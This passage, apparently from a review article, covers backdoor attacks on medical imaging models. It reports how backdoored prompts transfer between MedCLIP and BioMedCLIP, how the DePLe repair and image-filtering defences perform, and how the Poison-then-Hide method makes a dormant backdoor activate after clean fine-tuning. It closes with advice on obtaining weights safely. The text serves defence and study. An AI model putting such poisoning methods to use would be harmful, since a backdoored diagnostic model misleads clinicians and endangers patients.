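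If an attack built on BioMedCLIP succeeds 99 percent of the time and one transferred from MedCLIP succeeds 92 percent, BAD is 0.07. A low BAD is worse for the hospital because it means the backdoor still works after the transfer.

When the attack was transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, BAD was below 0.1, so the attack must have kept a success rate of roughly 90 percent or more. It was considerably weaker when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Between the two pathology models, transfer varied little with direction but did vary with the dataset. The backdoor transferred worst on Kather, a set of bowel-tissue images, and best on DigestPath, another set of digestive-tissue images.

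A backdoored prompt is most dangerous when both BAD and CAD are low. On DigestPath, BAD was near zero but CAD was substantial. The backdoor still worked, but the prompt performed noticeably worse on clean images, so a hospital that tested it on such images might have rejected it.

The experiment varied the prompt and the trigger together, so it doesn't separate their effects. BioMedCLIP responds readily to a plain patch under a poisoned prompt, which may help explain why attacks transfer to it so well.

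### Repairing a prompt

Khan and colleagues also propose a repair called DePLe. The defender trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images and uses the suspect prompt as an example of what to avoid. Training minimises

L = L_ce − (1/C) Σᵢ |t′ᵢ − tᵢ|²

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss on the clean images, C is the number of classes, and tᵢ and t′ᵢ are the text vectors for class i under the new and the suspect prompt. The second term lowers the loss as the two vectors for each class move apart. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 sim(t′ᵢ, tᵢ), which ranges from 0 for identical vectors to 4 for opposite ones. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the new prompt to classify clean X-rays correctly while moving its text vectors away from those the attacker arranged.

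They compared DePLe with four ways of altering each image before it enters the model. Gaussian blur mixes neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Feature squeezing, as used here, appears to replace each pixel with the median of a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones.

Each cell in the table gives attack success first and clean accuracy second, in percent.

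| Defence | MedCLIP, COVID-19 | MedCLIP, RSNA pneumonia | MedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 | BioMedCLIP, RSNA pneumonia | BioMedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 / 81.3 | 99.5 / 61.0 | 99.1 / 47.2 | 100 / 84.1 | 99.9 / 63.6 | 99.6 / 36.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 59.9 / 82.0 | 51.8 / 59.9 | 55.6 / 47.0 | 91.4 / 81.9 | 73.3 / 60.0 | 82.1 / 35.3 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 / 79.6 | 46.0 / 59.0 | 50.3 / 46.0 | 88.4 / 73.8 | 79.4 / 57.6 | 83.7 / 32.8 |
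| Feature squeezing | 52.2 / 78.9 | 65.7 / 60.3 | 58.7 / 46.2 | 97.3 / 84.9 | 96.4 / 63.1 | 96.5 / 36.8 |
| Pixel deflection | 63.8 / 66.2 | 31.8 / 34.3 | 47.6 / 32.5 | 56.8 / 49.1 | 51.4 / 40.7 | 53.9 / 22.5 |
| DePLe | 5.1 / 83.3 | 33.4 / 68.0 | 19.2 / 50.5 | 54.4 / 83.4 | 30.8 / 57.7 | 42.5 / 35.9 |

Averaged over the six columns, DePLe reduced attack success to 31 percent and left clean accuracy roughly unchanged. Pixel deflection came second at 51 percent, but it cut average accuracy from 62 to 41 percent. With the other three defenses, between 67 and 78 percent of attacks still succeeded.

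Blurring and compression remove faint noise much better than they remove a patch 24 pixels wide. That would explain why they helped more on MedCLIP, where the attack relied heavily on the noise, than on BioMedCLIP, where a patch was enough.

DePLe falls well short of removing the backdoor. After the repair, BioMedCLIP still assigned the attacker's label to between 31 and 54 percent of triggered X-rays. Some of these were ordinary mistakes, particularly on the pneumonia images, where the model was often wrong without a trigger. On tissue images, the attack still succeeded 21 to 67 percent of the time. Simple JPEG compression did better than DePLe on two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

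A hospital with enough clean images to run DePLe could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one. Khan and colleagues report that DePLe's gains in clean accuracy disappear without the suspect prompt as a reference, but they don't give the attack's success rate in that case, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from DePLe and how much from replacing the prompt. They also leave attackers who know about DePLe to future work.

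DePLe can't repair DenseNet121 because the model has no text prompt. The nearest equivalent is to replace the output layer. Most users already do this, and it leaves nearly seven million other weights unchanged.

### A backdoor that wakes up after clean training

The attacks described so far are already active in the file the user downloads, so a good enough test of that file could in principle find them. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can instead lie dormant in pretrained weights and become active when the user fine-tunes them on clean data. The backdoor survived even when the user retrained every layer.

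The clearest example comes from satellite photographs. A ResNet-50 released by the attacker gave the target label to 0.01 percent of images containing the trigger. After fine-tuning on clean photographs, the model gave that label to 87 percent of triggered images and correctly classified 93 percent of ordinary ones.

Their medical test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals, labelled by whether they show a tumour. The target label was "no tumour". The victim fine-tuned on clean images from three hospitals and tested the model on a fourth. By the usual measure, the attack success rate was 92 percent for ResNet-50, 73 percent for CLIP and 72 percent for DINOv2.

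As in the COVID-Net study, the usual success rate includes images that already belonged to the target class, so an older attack that changed the answer on fewer than 2 percent of tumour images still scored 57 percent. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues therefore also measured success on only the tumour images that the model classified correctly without the trigger. The trigger made ResNet-50 misclassify 72 percent of these images and DINOv2 40 percent. Two older attacks reached 58 and 63 percent on the same ResNet-50 test, and the margins of error overlap, so the danger to pathology models doesn't depend on this one method.

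They tried seven defences, but on the satellite models and not on tissue.

| Defence | Result on satellite photographs |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Flagged none of 5 models before fine-tuning and 1 of 5 after, without identifying the target label |
| DECREE, another search for triggers | Flagged none |
| Fine-pruning | Cut success from 87% to 20% and accuracy from 93% to 62%; success returned to 48% after more clean training |
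| MIMIC, which retrains the model to imitate a reference model | Cut success below 4%, but it rose to between 7% and 47% after more clean training |
| DeDe, which filters suspicious images | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| MARTINI, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains | Left success at 82% after clean training |
| CLIP-Inspector | Flagged all 5 poisoned CLIP models and cut success to 2%, with 95% accuracy |

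CLIP-Inspector was clearly the best, but it works only on CLIP models. MIMIC did much better with a known-clean reference model than with a pruned copy of the suspect model. The rebounds after more training are a practical problem because hospitals often update a model when new scans arrive.

The attack works only if the attacker anticipates the user's task and has similar images with the same target label. When an attacker prepared a model for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the success rate by the stricter measure was 0.04 percent. The backdoor also failed when the user's clean data included most of the images the attacker had poisoned, with correct labels. This overlap could matter for chest X-rays, because the attacker and user might both use ChestX-ray14.

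Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues tested neither DenseNet121 nor chest X-rays. They mention pneumonia X-rays only as an example of images an attacker might collect. Their results make a dormant backdoor in DenseNet121 plausible, but its success rate is unknown.

### Downloading DenseNet121 weights

An attacker who plants a backdoor in chest X-ray weights can guess fairly easily how they will be used, because the file's name shows their purpose. TorchXRayVision's models even include a list of the findings they predict. ImageNet weights are used in many kinds of projects, so an attacker would have a harder time choosing a task and a target label. This is a modest reason to prefer ImageNet weights from a well-known source when they perform about as well as chest X-ray weights.

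Downloading weights from the original publisher and comparing the file's hash with one the publisher posted separately protects against the altered copies that Jin, Huang and colleagues considered, but not against poisoning that happened before the publisher released the file. The user should also find out which earlier weights the publisher started from, since those could carry a backdoor too.

Downloaded code needs the same care as downloaded weights. DenseNet121's structure is public and standard, so a user can build the network from a trusted library and take only the weights from the download. This should keep out a backdoor hidden in altered code.

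Fine-tuning every layer is safer than training only the last few, because frozen layers preserve any backdoor they contain. But it doesn't guarantee a clean model, since the targeted backdoors in COVID-Net survived training on clean data, and a dormant backdoor might not work until training begins. The team should therefore include the fine-tuned model in any search for triggers and repeat the search after each update.

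These precautions also assume that the hospital's own images are clean. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers a user who can trust neither the downloaded network nor the local data, and finds that existing defences have serious limitations in that situation. It instead identifies a small core that the user can trust and builds the rest of the model from it.
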